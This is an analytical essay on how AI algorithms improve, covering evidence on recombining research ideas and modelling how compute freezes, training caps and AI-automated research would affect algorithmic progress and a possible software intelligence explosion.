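*CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025) is a much larger collection that covers AI research as a whole. Trained annotators read 580 abstracts of AI papers and marked any passage that described the paper's contribution as a recombination. Sternlicht and Hope then trained a language model on these examples and applied it to AI abstracts from 2019 to 2024.

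The model found 28,164 recombinations. About two thirds were blends, which join several concepts into one method, such as combining deep learning with archaeologists' knowledge to date bronzes. The rest were inspirations, in which an idea from one field inspires a solution in another, as when a robotics paper modelled exploration on the way dogs herd sheep. Only 10% of the blends crossed disciplines, compared with 54% of the inspirations.

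Recombination is evidently common in how AI researchers describe their work, but the collection cannot show what share of AI ideas recombination produces. The annotators found no recombination in 54% of their abstracts, even though Sternlicht and Hope had used keywords to select papers likely to contain one. The extraction also makes errors. Another language model checked 2,000 examples and classified about 81% as correct. In the main test against human annotations, the extraction model recovered only 37% of the recombinations, with partial credit for incomplete ones.

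A more basic limit is that an abstract shows what researchers chose to emphasise. This evidence therefore misses combinations of standard parts that researchers do not mention, and includes routine choices that they call "inspired by" the brain. The collection also does not measure how much each idea improved performance, so a method nobody used again counts as much as a breakthrough.

Sternlicht and Hope also tested whether recombinations are predictable, which matters for how much good judgement can replace search. They gave a program a research problem and one half of a recombination and asked it to rank candidates for the other half. Training on earlier papers improved the median rank of the true answer from 1,305 to 194, though the true answer was still in the top ten only 18% of the time. What researchers combine evidently follows patterns, but a program that can predict which combinations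 people will publish cannot necessarily predict which ones will work well.

### Crossing pairs of methods

Experiments can test more directly whether combinations work. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a search algorithm selects which versions to develop further. One task was to merge different laboratories' measurements of gene activity in single cells, removing differences caused by the laboratories while keeping the biological ones.

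Researchers started with 11 methods that a system had already implemented and asked it to write a hybrid of each of the 55 possible pairs. Of these hybrids, 24 beat both parent methods, 22 beat only one and 9 beat neither.

Chance alone would account for much of the 44% success rate. If a hybrid's quality were another draw from the same distribution as its parents', it would be the best of the three one time in three and the worst equally often. About 18 hybrids would then be better than both parents, and about 18 would be worse than both. In fact, 24 were better than both, a third more than expected, and only 9 were worse than both, half as many as expected. Combining two methods seems to have been a fairly safe way to get a decent method, but a less reliable way to get an exceptional one.

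Comparison with published methods gives a similar result. 29 of the 55 hybrids (53%) beat everything on the public leaderboard, but so did 6 of the 11 parent methods that the system started from (55%). The hybrids also had their own round of search, so a fair test would give each parent a second round of the same length.

Recombination did better in a second task, forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. About the same share of hybrids beat both parents (11 of 26), but 10 of the 26 also beat the official combined forecast. Only one of the eight reimplemented forecasting models did so. The best hybrids tended to combine different kinds of model, such as a model of how disease spreads and a statistical model of recent trends. Two simple models appeared most often in the successful hybrids, which fits the idea that a few ingredients support many combinations.

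In the clearest case of useful recombination, the system combined two methods without being asked to. While improving BBKNN for the single-cell task, it first applied an older method, ComBat, on its 429th attempt. ComBat removes differences that affect the data as a whole, and BBKNN removes local ones. Aygün and colleagues confirmed by hand that the ComBat step was critical to the improvement, and the resulting program scored 14% higher than the best published method.

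These results are for scientific software, where a computer can score each attempt quickly. The system's scores typically levelled off after 300 to 1,000 attempts, so 55 full searches would take 16,500 to 55,000 tests. Testing that many ways to train a language model would take far more compute, except at very small scale. The experiment therefore supports the claim that useful combinations are common, but it was not subject to the constraint that matters most in Weitzman's model, which is limited resources for testing combinations.

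### What would count against recombination

Showing that a method has ancestors is only weak evidence that recombination drives progress, so the hypothesis has to be tested by predictions that could fail. If it is right, bursts of new methods should follow the arrival of each ingredient they use, and later methods should lose much of their value without the earlier ones they build on. Evidence against it would be that hybrids did no better than equally thorough work on a single method, or that researchers without an important ingredient regularly found equally good methods that did not need it.

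Another possibility is that progress comes from replacing ideas. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) contrasts this displacement view with recombination and notes that even studies that measure conceptual novelty directly find that the benefits of recombination are highly conditional. The transformer fits both views, because Vaswani and colleagues reused parts made for recurrent networks in a design that then replaced those networks. A stronger case for displacement would be a major method that discarded most of its predecessors' parts as well as their overall design.

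No recombination model appears to have been fitted to the history of AI algorithms, and the closest work concerns other subjects. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models AI as a tool that helps researchers combine ideas, with the largest proportional benefit for ideas that are far apart. It does not model how AI algorithms arise. Teng mentions software only as an example of recombination and has data only on anti-allergic drugs.

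In those data, 44% of all new drugs from 1990 to 2010 were recombinations that used a building block new to the firm and pioneered by another, while 35% combined only blocks the firm had used before. If AI methods follow a similar pattern, AI companies that keep their methods secret would put many useful combinations out of each other's reach.

Fitting such a model to AI would require a list of methods with their dates, the earlier methods each one used, and their compute-equivalent gains at several scales. Barnett's catalogue has dates and development costs, METR's has gains and broad origins for one small contest, and *CHIMERA* has the earlier methods used but no gains. All three leave out most of the failures, which researchers would also need. Whether recombination speeds progress up or lets it slow down depends largely on the share of combinations that fail and whether that share rises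 as methods accumulate.

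## A compute freeze while people do the research

A government or a company could freeze the size of the largest training run, the compute used for experiments, or the total stock of chips. The effects are easiest to see if people do all the research, because AI models then don't speed up the search for better ones.

### Three kinds of freeze

If each training run is capped at 10²⁶ FLOP, nobody can benefit from a method that helps only above that scale. The cap also limits validation, because test runs cannot exceed it either. It does little to limit discovery, since laboratories can keep buying chips and run as many experiments below the cap as they can afford.

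Freezing the compute used for experiments mainly limits discovery. The number of experiments per year stops rising, and each large validation run uses compute that could have gone to many small ones. But final training runs can keep growing, so methods that need larger scale can still come into use. Each new model also tests its methods at a new scale, so some validation continues.

If the total stock of compute stops growing, all three gates eventually become fixed, but laboratories can first reallocate the compute they have. A laboratory that spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs could make its largest run five times bigger by raising that share to half, leaving less for experiments. Laboratories can also use their chips more efficiently. FlashAttention saves time without reducing FLOP, and it cut training from 484 minutes to 320 for the larger of the two small models that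 Sanderson and colleagues trained. Under a frozen stock, that saving is equivalent to having about 50% more chips for that run, though it would not allow a bigger model under a cap counted in FLOP.

Some proposals resemble a freeze but let research compute keep growing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, which includes experiments, training more capable models and the inference that supports this work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of a company today, the share is 64%. Cutting it to 15% would reduce research compute by a factor of 4.3, but if the company's total compute grew 3.3x a year, like the industry's, research compute would return to its old level after about 15 months. In *Comparing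 AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) also expect such a cap to cause an immediate slowdown, and they expect the longer-term effect to come from limits on which AI models may help with research.

### The same freeze in each model

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency (A) has been growing 3x a year, and that research effort then stops growing, both people and experiment compute. With constant effort, Jones's 1995 equation gives

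A(t) = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β),

where A starts at 1, t is the number of years since the freeze, and g is the growth rate at the start (ln 3, or about 1.1 a year). The exponent λ drops out because effort no longer changes. If β is 1, the formula is a straight line. Efficiency rises by 1.1 times its starting level every year, so it reaches 4.3x after three years, when the old trend would have given 27x.

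The table applies the same freeze to the other models. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Model | What stays constant | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, no freeze | – | 27x | 59,000x |
| Endless pool, λ = β = 1 | Research effort | 4.3x | 12x |
| Finite pool with gains of 1,000x left | Research effort | 14x | 240x |
| Weitzman's pairs, efficiency proportional to ideas | Spending on tests | 4.3x | 12x |
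| Jones's recipes, exponential distribution | New ingredients per year | 4.3x | 12x |
| Jones's recipes, normal distribution | New ingredients per year | 2.8x | 4.8x |
| Basic adjacent possible equation, pairs only | Nothing | Infinite after 11 months | – |
| Extreme compute gate, A starting at a tenth of training compute | Research effort and training compute | 4.3x | 10x, then no more |

Growth becomes linear in Weitzman's model because a constant budget produces a constant number of new ideas. In Jones's model, it becomes linear if the distribution of quality is exponential, because each new ingredient then adds a constant amount to the best quality. If each of Weitzman's ideas instead made training a fixed percentage more efficient, the freeze would not slow progress. But then the growing effort of past years should have made progress accelerate, which does not fit a steady 3x a year.

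The finite pool produces surprisingly fast progress because its easy gains come quickly. Researchers working on the endless pool would need about 900 years to get the same 1,000x. So the finite pool doesn't necessarily predict less progress in the first decade. Whether it does depends on how much improvement is left. With only 10x remaining, efficiency would have risen 5.8x after three years and 9.8x after ten.

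The basic adjacent possible equation predicts explosive growth with or without a compute freeze, because it has no resource limit. If the number of new ideas per year were fixed, its row would match Weitzman's.

In the extreme gated model, C = min(A, T) × T, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. Starting from a tenth of T, at constant effort, this takes a little over eight years. It would take 90 years from a hundredth of T, and if A had already reached T, progress would stop as soon as the freeze began. Nobody has measured the ratio of A to T.

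These figures assume that effort and compute both stop growing. A cap on only the largest training run would let effort keep growing, and the models would then disagree much more. In the pool and recombination models, efficiency would keep tripling every year. In the gated model, A would grow by the remaining factor of ten in about two years instead of eight, and then progress would end.

### Forecasting time horizons from compute

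Whitfill and colleagues worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. If Y is the horizon, E experiment compute and T training compute, their model is

Y = F(A × T),

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute, through some function F. The second is Jones's equation with experiment compute as its only input. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. They also assume that T and E both grow in proportion to total research compute. If that total grows at a rate g, the horizon grows at a rate of

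γ × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that γ is constant. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the horizon.

They estimate γ at 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for the return to research at OpenAI. Together these imply that 1% more research compute goes with a horizon about 0.9% longer. In their OpenAI data, assembled partly from tax filings, compute and the horizon did grow at nearly the same rate.

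The assumption that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress is harder to defend. Whitfill and colleagues chose it partly for simplicity and call it contestable, since it rules out runaway progress from AI researchers on fixed compute. In an appendix, they model human labour as about two thirds of research effort, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute stops growing entirely, the horizon in the same formula still doubles about every five years from hiring alone.

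Those are long-run rates. Whitfill and colleagues can ignore the transition to them because compute has been growing so fast that algorithmic progress adjusts within months. In a complete freeze, the transition can last for decades. If efficiency rose 4.3x in three years and 12x in ten, as in the endless pool, a γ of 0.45 would lengthen a one-week horizon to 1.9 weeks after three years and 3.1 weeks after ten. At the seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues started from, it would have reached 35 weeks after three years.

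To check whether γ is constant, they used the same Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models from which they got the 0.45. They inferred most of the horizons from other test scores. Only Llama was measured directly on METR's own tasks, and less carefully than usual. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

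This supports the first equation, but it is not evidence for the second, because comparing models that use the same algorithms cannot show what produces better algorithms. The second equation matters more for a freeze.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because AI reaches those milestones later, so more of the wait falls in the period of slower compute growth. The flattening in the test data would lengthen the delays further. When they allowed γ to fall as compute grew, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

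### Where time horizons stand now

Horizons have since grown much faster than the trend behind this forecast. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, added in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If horizons had doubled every seven months from there, the frontier would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026. But Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

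The newer figure comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its old set of tasks, so it needed longer tasks for the new figure.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is hard to fit into the model of Whitfill and colleagues. With a γ of 0.45, effective compute would have to grow about 160x a year. If training compute grows 4x a year, algorithms would have to supply the other 40x, which is more than the top of the interval they estimated for earlier years. More likely, the horizon has become more sensitive to effective compute, or something outside the model is contributing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points to reinforcement learning, which has driven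 gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. AI help with the research itself is another possible explanation.

Compute has not slowed yet, so the horizon's fast growth does not refute the forecast of a slowdown. The stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, so the horizon is now growing about twice as fast as the stock. At OpenAI, compute and the horizon used to grow at about the same rate. A forecast for a freeze therefore depends on why the horizon began to grow faster than compute. If laboratories found a better use for the compute they already had, some of the extra speed could continue during a freeze, at least until the new method's easy gains ran out.

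The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated the growth of the horizon while models were in that range, but it cannot explain the later acceleration, because the frontier was by then well above 30 minutes.

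A one-week horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a week of a researcher's work. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and METR compares AI with people who are new to the project. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's horizon may still measure the trend well, but it is a poor guide to how much research people can hand over to AI.

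### How long would a training cap hold?

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters reason that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, so the cap would allow more capable models over time. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the cap in just over four years. They therefore also want to ban some algorithmic research, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea".

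Forethought objects that this rate comes from a period in which training runs were growing. If most gains depend on scale, efficiency at a fixed scale improves more slowly, so the cap holds longer and there is less need for the ban. For small models, Forethought derives a halving of the required compute every 13 months. At that rate, the same model would fit under the cap after about seven years. But most of that improvement came from the one-time switch from LSTMs to transformers. At the 1.24x yearly efficiency gain that Patel and Han measured for model recipes without better data, fitting the model under the cap would take about 21 years.

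All these slower rates describe models trained with about 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP, at least 100,000 times less than the cap allows. Nobody has measured the rate at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the one that matters. Developers under the cap would also start with every method found at larger scale and, unless the treaty forbade it, could use existing large models to teach smaller ones. They could make up for some of the missing training by using more compute for inference. For these reasons, a cap would probably erode faster than the small-scale rates imply, even if it held longer than four years.

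Sanderson and colleagues argue instead that progress would continue even if compute froze tomorrow, and that hardware controls alone cannot stop it. They point to three methods that together made training their smaller model 3.5x more efficient, a gain worth about 14 months at the old pace. But all three methods are already in use, and their combined gain was only 1.8x in the larger model. The result shows that such methods exist, but it doesn't show how many remain to be found. Their other example, DeepSeek, supports both sides. It came close to the frontier with restricted hardware, but they also quote its chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

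Barnett's catalogue of innovations is stronger evidence that research would continue. About half of the innovations took less compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train, and even multi-token prediction, one of the more compute-intensive ones, would have fitted under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. This is consistent with Forethought, because Barnett counted the compute researchers needed to develop a method, while Forethought is concerned with how much the method helps at a given scale. A training cap therefore does little to stop researchers from finding ideas but more to limit what they gain from them, and only the limit on gains determines how soon the cap fails.

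### If research changes direction

Research done while compute was growing may understate what laboratories would find at a fixed scale, because they had little reason to look. Sanderson and colleagues expect a plateau in hardware to push research towards methods that get more out of each operation, and to increase interest in reworking scale-dependent methods so that they need less compute. For example, a laboratory with capped compute might look for a version of mixture of experts that works well in smaller models.

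In the endless-pool model with λ and β both at 1, such a change of direction makes efficiency grow faster, but still linearly. Suppose that efficiency at the capped scale was growing 1.6x a year, and that half of all research effort had gone to methods that help only above the cap. At constant effort, efficiency would rise 5.7x in ten years. If the researchers working on those methods switched to ones that help at the capped scale, and were equally productive, it would rise 10.4x. That is a large difference for anyone relying on the cap, but 10.4x is still far below the 110x that steady growth of 1.6x a year would bring. The gain would be smaller if researchers duplicated one another's work, and larger if the neglected methods were easy to find.

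Limiting research would be the obvious way to prevent this, but its effect also depends on the model. In the endless-pool model, halving research effort halves the yearly gain if λ is 1, but cuts it by 24% if λ is 0.39, as in Stockfish. If ideas come from recombination, secrecy can slow progress by keeping ingredients apart, though nobody can withdraw those already public. If a few early steps open up many later ones, blocking those few would be very effective, but regulators would have to recognise them in advance.

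Limiting experiment compute doesn't require anyone to judge ideas, but someone has to classify workloads. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify each as capabilities research or not, and publish totals that an independent auditor has checked. They concede that capabilities research is hard to define crisply. A cap on the largest training run is simpler to define because it limits one number per model, but it would still let experiment compute grow.

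## A compute freeze once AI does the research

If AI systems do the research, a better algorithm can produce a more capable AI researcher with the same training compute, or let more copies run on the same chips. Those researchers then look for the next algorithm, and this loop could keep progress fast even if compute stopped growing. Freezing the total stock of chips would stop a second loop, in which more capable AI earns money to buy more chips, so the first loop would have to keep progress fast by itself.

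### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths. Progress becomes self-sustaining if

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1.

All the gains are proportional. If the product is 1.2, a 10% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further gain of about 12%, and each round is larger than the last. If the product is 0.8, the further gain is about 8%, and the gains shrink toward zero with each round.

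Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on a combined score that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 38 tests. In past models, tripling training compute raised the index by about 7 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Under that assumption, and with a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

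Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. Tripling efficiency would therefore raise research effort about 1.9-fold, but effort would have to triple to keep progress at the same rate.

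Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and engineering is only part of research, so the true average was probably lower. But the effect of each point has probably been growing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing 10x a year, as Ho guessed, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. At Tadepalli's 2.5x a year, the threshold rises to 18%. On this calibration, the loop is probably still too weak, but it could be strong enough.

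A second way to estimate the middle link makes a self-sustaining loop look less likely. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents by a factor for how much capability is worth compared with extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues derive a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 from earlier studies. At 0.3, the loop could sustain itself only if at least about half of all research spending went to running agents. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget on agents would not be enough. However, the factor is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and models.

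A freeze could also weaken the third link. The figure of 7 points per tripling comes from a period when training compute kept growing. If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, better algorithms would add fewer points at constant compute, and the 15% threshold would be too low.

### More copies and more capable copies

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that the index combines. Efficiency determines how much AI labour a given amount of compute can provide, while capability determines what share of research tasks AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. A million AI programmers cannot finish a project if people still have to do part of the work. An AI that can do every task achieves little if the chips can run only a few copies.

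If AI can do a share s of the tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research output by at most

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, automating half of all tasks raises output at most 5.9-fold. Automating 90% raises it at most 370-fold.

An explosion requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency improvements. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows, because the share of simulations that produce an explosion rises from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The 49% figure is probably too high for a complete compute freeze, because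 the model leaves out the experiments and training runs that a freeze would limit.

AI may also be able to improve only some of the algorithms. Suppose a training run divides its compute equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to cause growth spurts, which end unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

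### When experiments become the bottleneck

Researchers have to test most ideas about training, and tests take compute. Economists describe this kind of dependence with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

speed of progress = [½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

E is experiment compute and L is research labour, both relative to their levels before automation. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. At a ρ of 0, the formula becomes the square root of E × L, so more labour always helps. If ρ is negative and compute stays constant, progress can be at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as before.

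Suppose ρ is −0.4 and AI supplies 1,000 times as much labour. L^ρ is then 0.063, and its average with 1 is 0.53. Raising that average to the power −2.5 gives a speed of about 4.9. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 24x | 32x |
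| −0.1 | 3.0x | 18x | 109x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 3.2x | 32x | 1,000x | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI used −0.4 as an example, based on a study of US manufacturing. With that value, no number of AI researchers could make progress more than 5.7 times faster.

Progress would also slow after reaching its top speed if ideas kept getting harder to find. The endless pool from the previous section provides an example, with λ and β both at 1 and efficiency tripling every year before the freeze. If unlimited AI labour arrived at once and ρ were −0.4, efficiency would rise 7.2x in the first year. It would stay ahead of the old trend for about two and a half years, but after ten years it would have risen 63x, compared with the old trend's 59,000x. With ρ at −0.2, it would stay ahead for about four and a half years and reach about 350x after ten.

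### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Forethought argues that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 in AI research, while economic estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Those estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every colleague were as good as the best one.

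Estimates of ρ are usually closer to 0 over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. Drawing on conversations with AI researchers, it also judges a top speed below 10x implausible, because unlimited labour could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the bad ones early.

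A stronger argument is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such, and better algorithms make experiments cheaper. Suppose a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as much AI labour. Both inputs then grow in step with A, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × A^λ.

Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1, whatever the value of ρ, because neither input stays fixed.

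This works less well if the compute needed for experiments falls more slowly than the compute needed for AI labour. When ρ is negative, the slower-growing input eventually limits how fast research can grow. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Gundlach and colleagues, put growth in pretraining efficiency at 2.5x a year at frontier scale but only 1.5x at small scale. If the efficiency of experiments grew 1.5x a year and that of AI labour 2.5x, the return to research would have to exceed about 2.3.

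Sceptics can also object that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms do not let a laboratory run more of these experiments if each one still uses the same fraction of its compute. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. But if the gains from algorithms depend on scale, larger training runs also raised measured progress, which could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new ideas.

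### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This elasticity, equal to 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the shortage eventually limits progress.

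Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour depends on how they measure compute. Using total research compute, they got 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Using the number of frontier-size experiments that compute could support, they got −0.10. Economic theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

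Both estimates reflect a fall in the share of research spending that went to wages. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, so a shift in spending towards it suggests that companies were substituting compute for people. But frontier models grew so fast that a single frontier-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share on such experiments despite the higher cost, they apparently could not use people instead.

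The data are too weak to show which of these readings is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. It also fixes the number of frontier-size experiments at a constant, which is a serious problem when estimating how companies responded to the cost of those experiments.

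The effect of a freeze depends heavily on how easily research labour can substitute for compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the two are substitutes, an explosion is possible at constant compute when the return to research is above 1. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1 and labour makes up half of research effort, the return must exceed 2. If they are complements, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that past discoveries make further percentage gains easier. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Their model does not, however, include the possibility that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and including it would relax the condition.

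### Forecasts at constant compute

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates progress after AI takes over all research at an AI company. The simulation replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labour. Compute stays constant, and ρ is 0.

The simulation draws four numbers at random.

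| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial increase in the speed of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Return to research, counting only AI labour | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Increase in speed from doubling parallel labour, in doublings | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

There is about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall AI progress will fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years will.

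Forethought assumes that software doubled every three months before automation. It counts gains in capability as equivalent extra copies. At the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling would take about 3% less time than the last if the return is 1.2, or about 15% more if it is 0.6. The return falls as software approaches its limits, so even a simulation that accelerates at first eventually slows.

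The 60% estimate depends mostly on the initial speed-up. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to compute, so three years of overall progress correspond to six years of software progress. A sixfold speed-up lasting a year would be enough, and the assumed distribution gives a 60% chance of at least that. Evidence for the speed-up comes largely from small surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model that gives 15x. If ρ were −0.4, the top speed would be 5.7x, slightly too slow for three years of overall progress in one.

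Forethought allows for some loss from keeping hardware at a fixed scale. In image recognition, efficiency doubled every nine months in one estimate but only every 16 months in another, which measured progress at a fixed level of performance. Forethought cut its estimate of the return by the same ratio. This correction is sensible, but it comes from a single test and cannot represent a hard compute gate.

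The distance to the limits of software is even less certain. Forethought estimates that human learning is 100 to a million times more efficient than training such an AI would be, then adds guesses about how far human learning is from the best possible. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a co-author agreed that the simulation should have used a much wider range. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

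The AI Futures Model, another simulation of takeoff, includes a stronger compute bottleneck. Based on interviews and surveys, it assumes that multiplying experiment compute by 10 raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while multiplying coding labour by 100 only doubles it. Extra coding labour alone can never raise effort more than 15-fold. The table shows runs in which experiment and training compute stop growing on different dates, using the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors.

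| Compute stops growing | AI automates coding | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The earlier freeze delays automated coding by about nine years, while the later freeze delays it by about one year. The later delay is shorter because the simulated laboratories have more chips and better AI by 2029 than in 2027. The exact dates depend on one person's parameters. The importance of timing should depend less on them, because any compute added before a freeze remains available afterwards.

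The same model can also compare a freeze with a deeper cut. If laboratories lose nine tenths of their research compute at the moment a freeze would have begun, the rest of takeoff takes about six times as long as under the freeze (80% interval 3.5 to 8). In a simplified version, the slowdown is

N = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)),

where f is the factor by which research effort falls. If β is 1 and effort falls fourfold, N is about 6.3.

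The slowdown is less than tenfold because research effort falls less than compute does. Slower training also gives researchers time to find more algorithms before reaching a given level of capability. The simulation treats AI training as one continuous run, so it probably understates the delay, since a laboratory that had to start a model from scratch would lose much more time.

### Picking the low apples

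These models treat AI labour as more of the same labour that people supply. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, instead compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. If s is the share of ideas within its reach, the share left on the tree is

s × e^(−a × x_A − h × x_H) + (1 − s) × e^(−h × x_H).

x_A and x_H are the amounts spent on agents and on people, and a and h measure how quickly each finds ideas. People can reach every apple, but agents contribute only to the first term.

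Suppose 30% of ideas are within reach, and agents search ten times as fast as people for the same money (a = 1, h = 0.1). The table shows what agents and people would each find alone.

| Units of money spent | Found by agents | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 29% | 26% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |

Agents do better than people until the budget reaches about 3.4 units, then fall behind. A second agent adds little because it looks for the same apples. A laboratory should therefore use agents first and then go back to people, who make progress at the same percentage rate as before. Each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress instead of a lasting acceleration.

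A chain reaction is still possible if better algorithms produce a more capable agent that can find ideas its predecessor could not. In the version of the model without further human effort, progress accelerates if the ideas just beyond the agent's reach are dense enough that each increase in reach leads to a larger one. Nobody knows how dense those ideas are.

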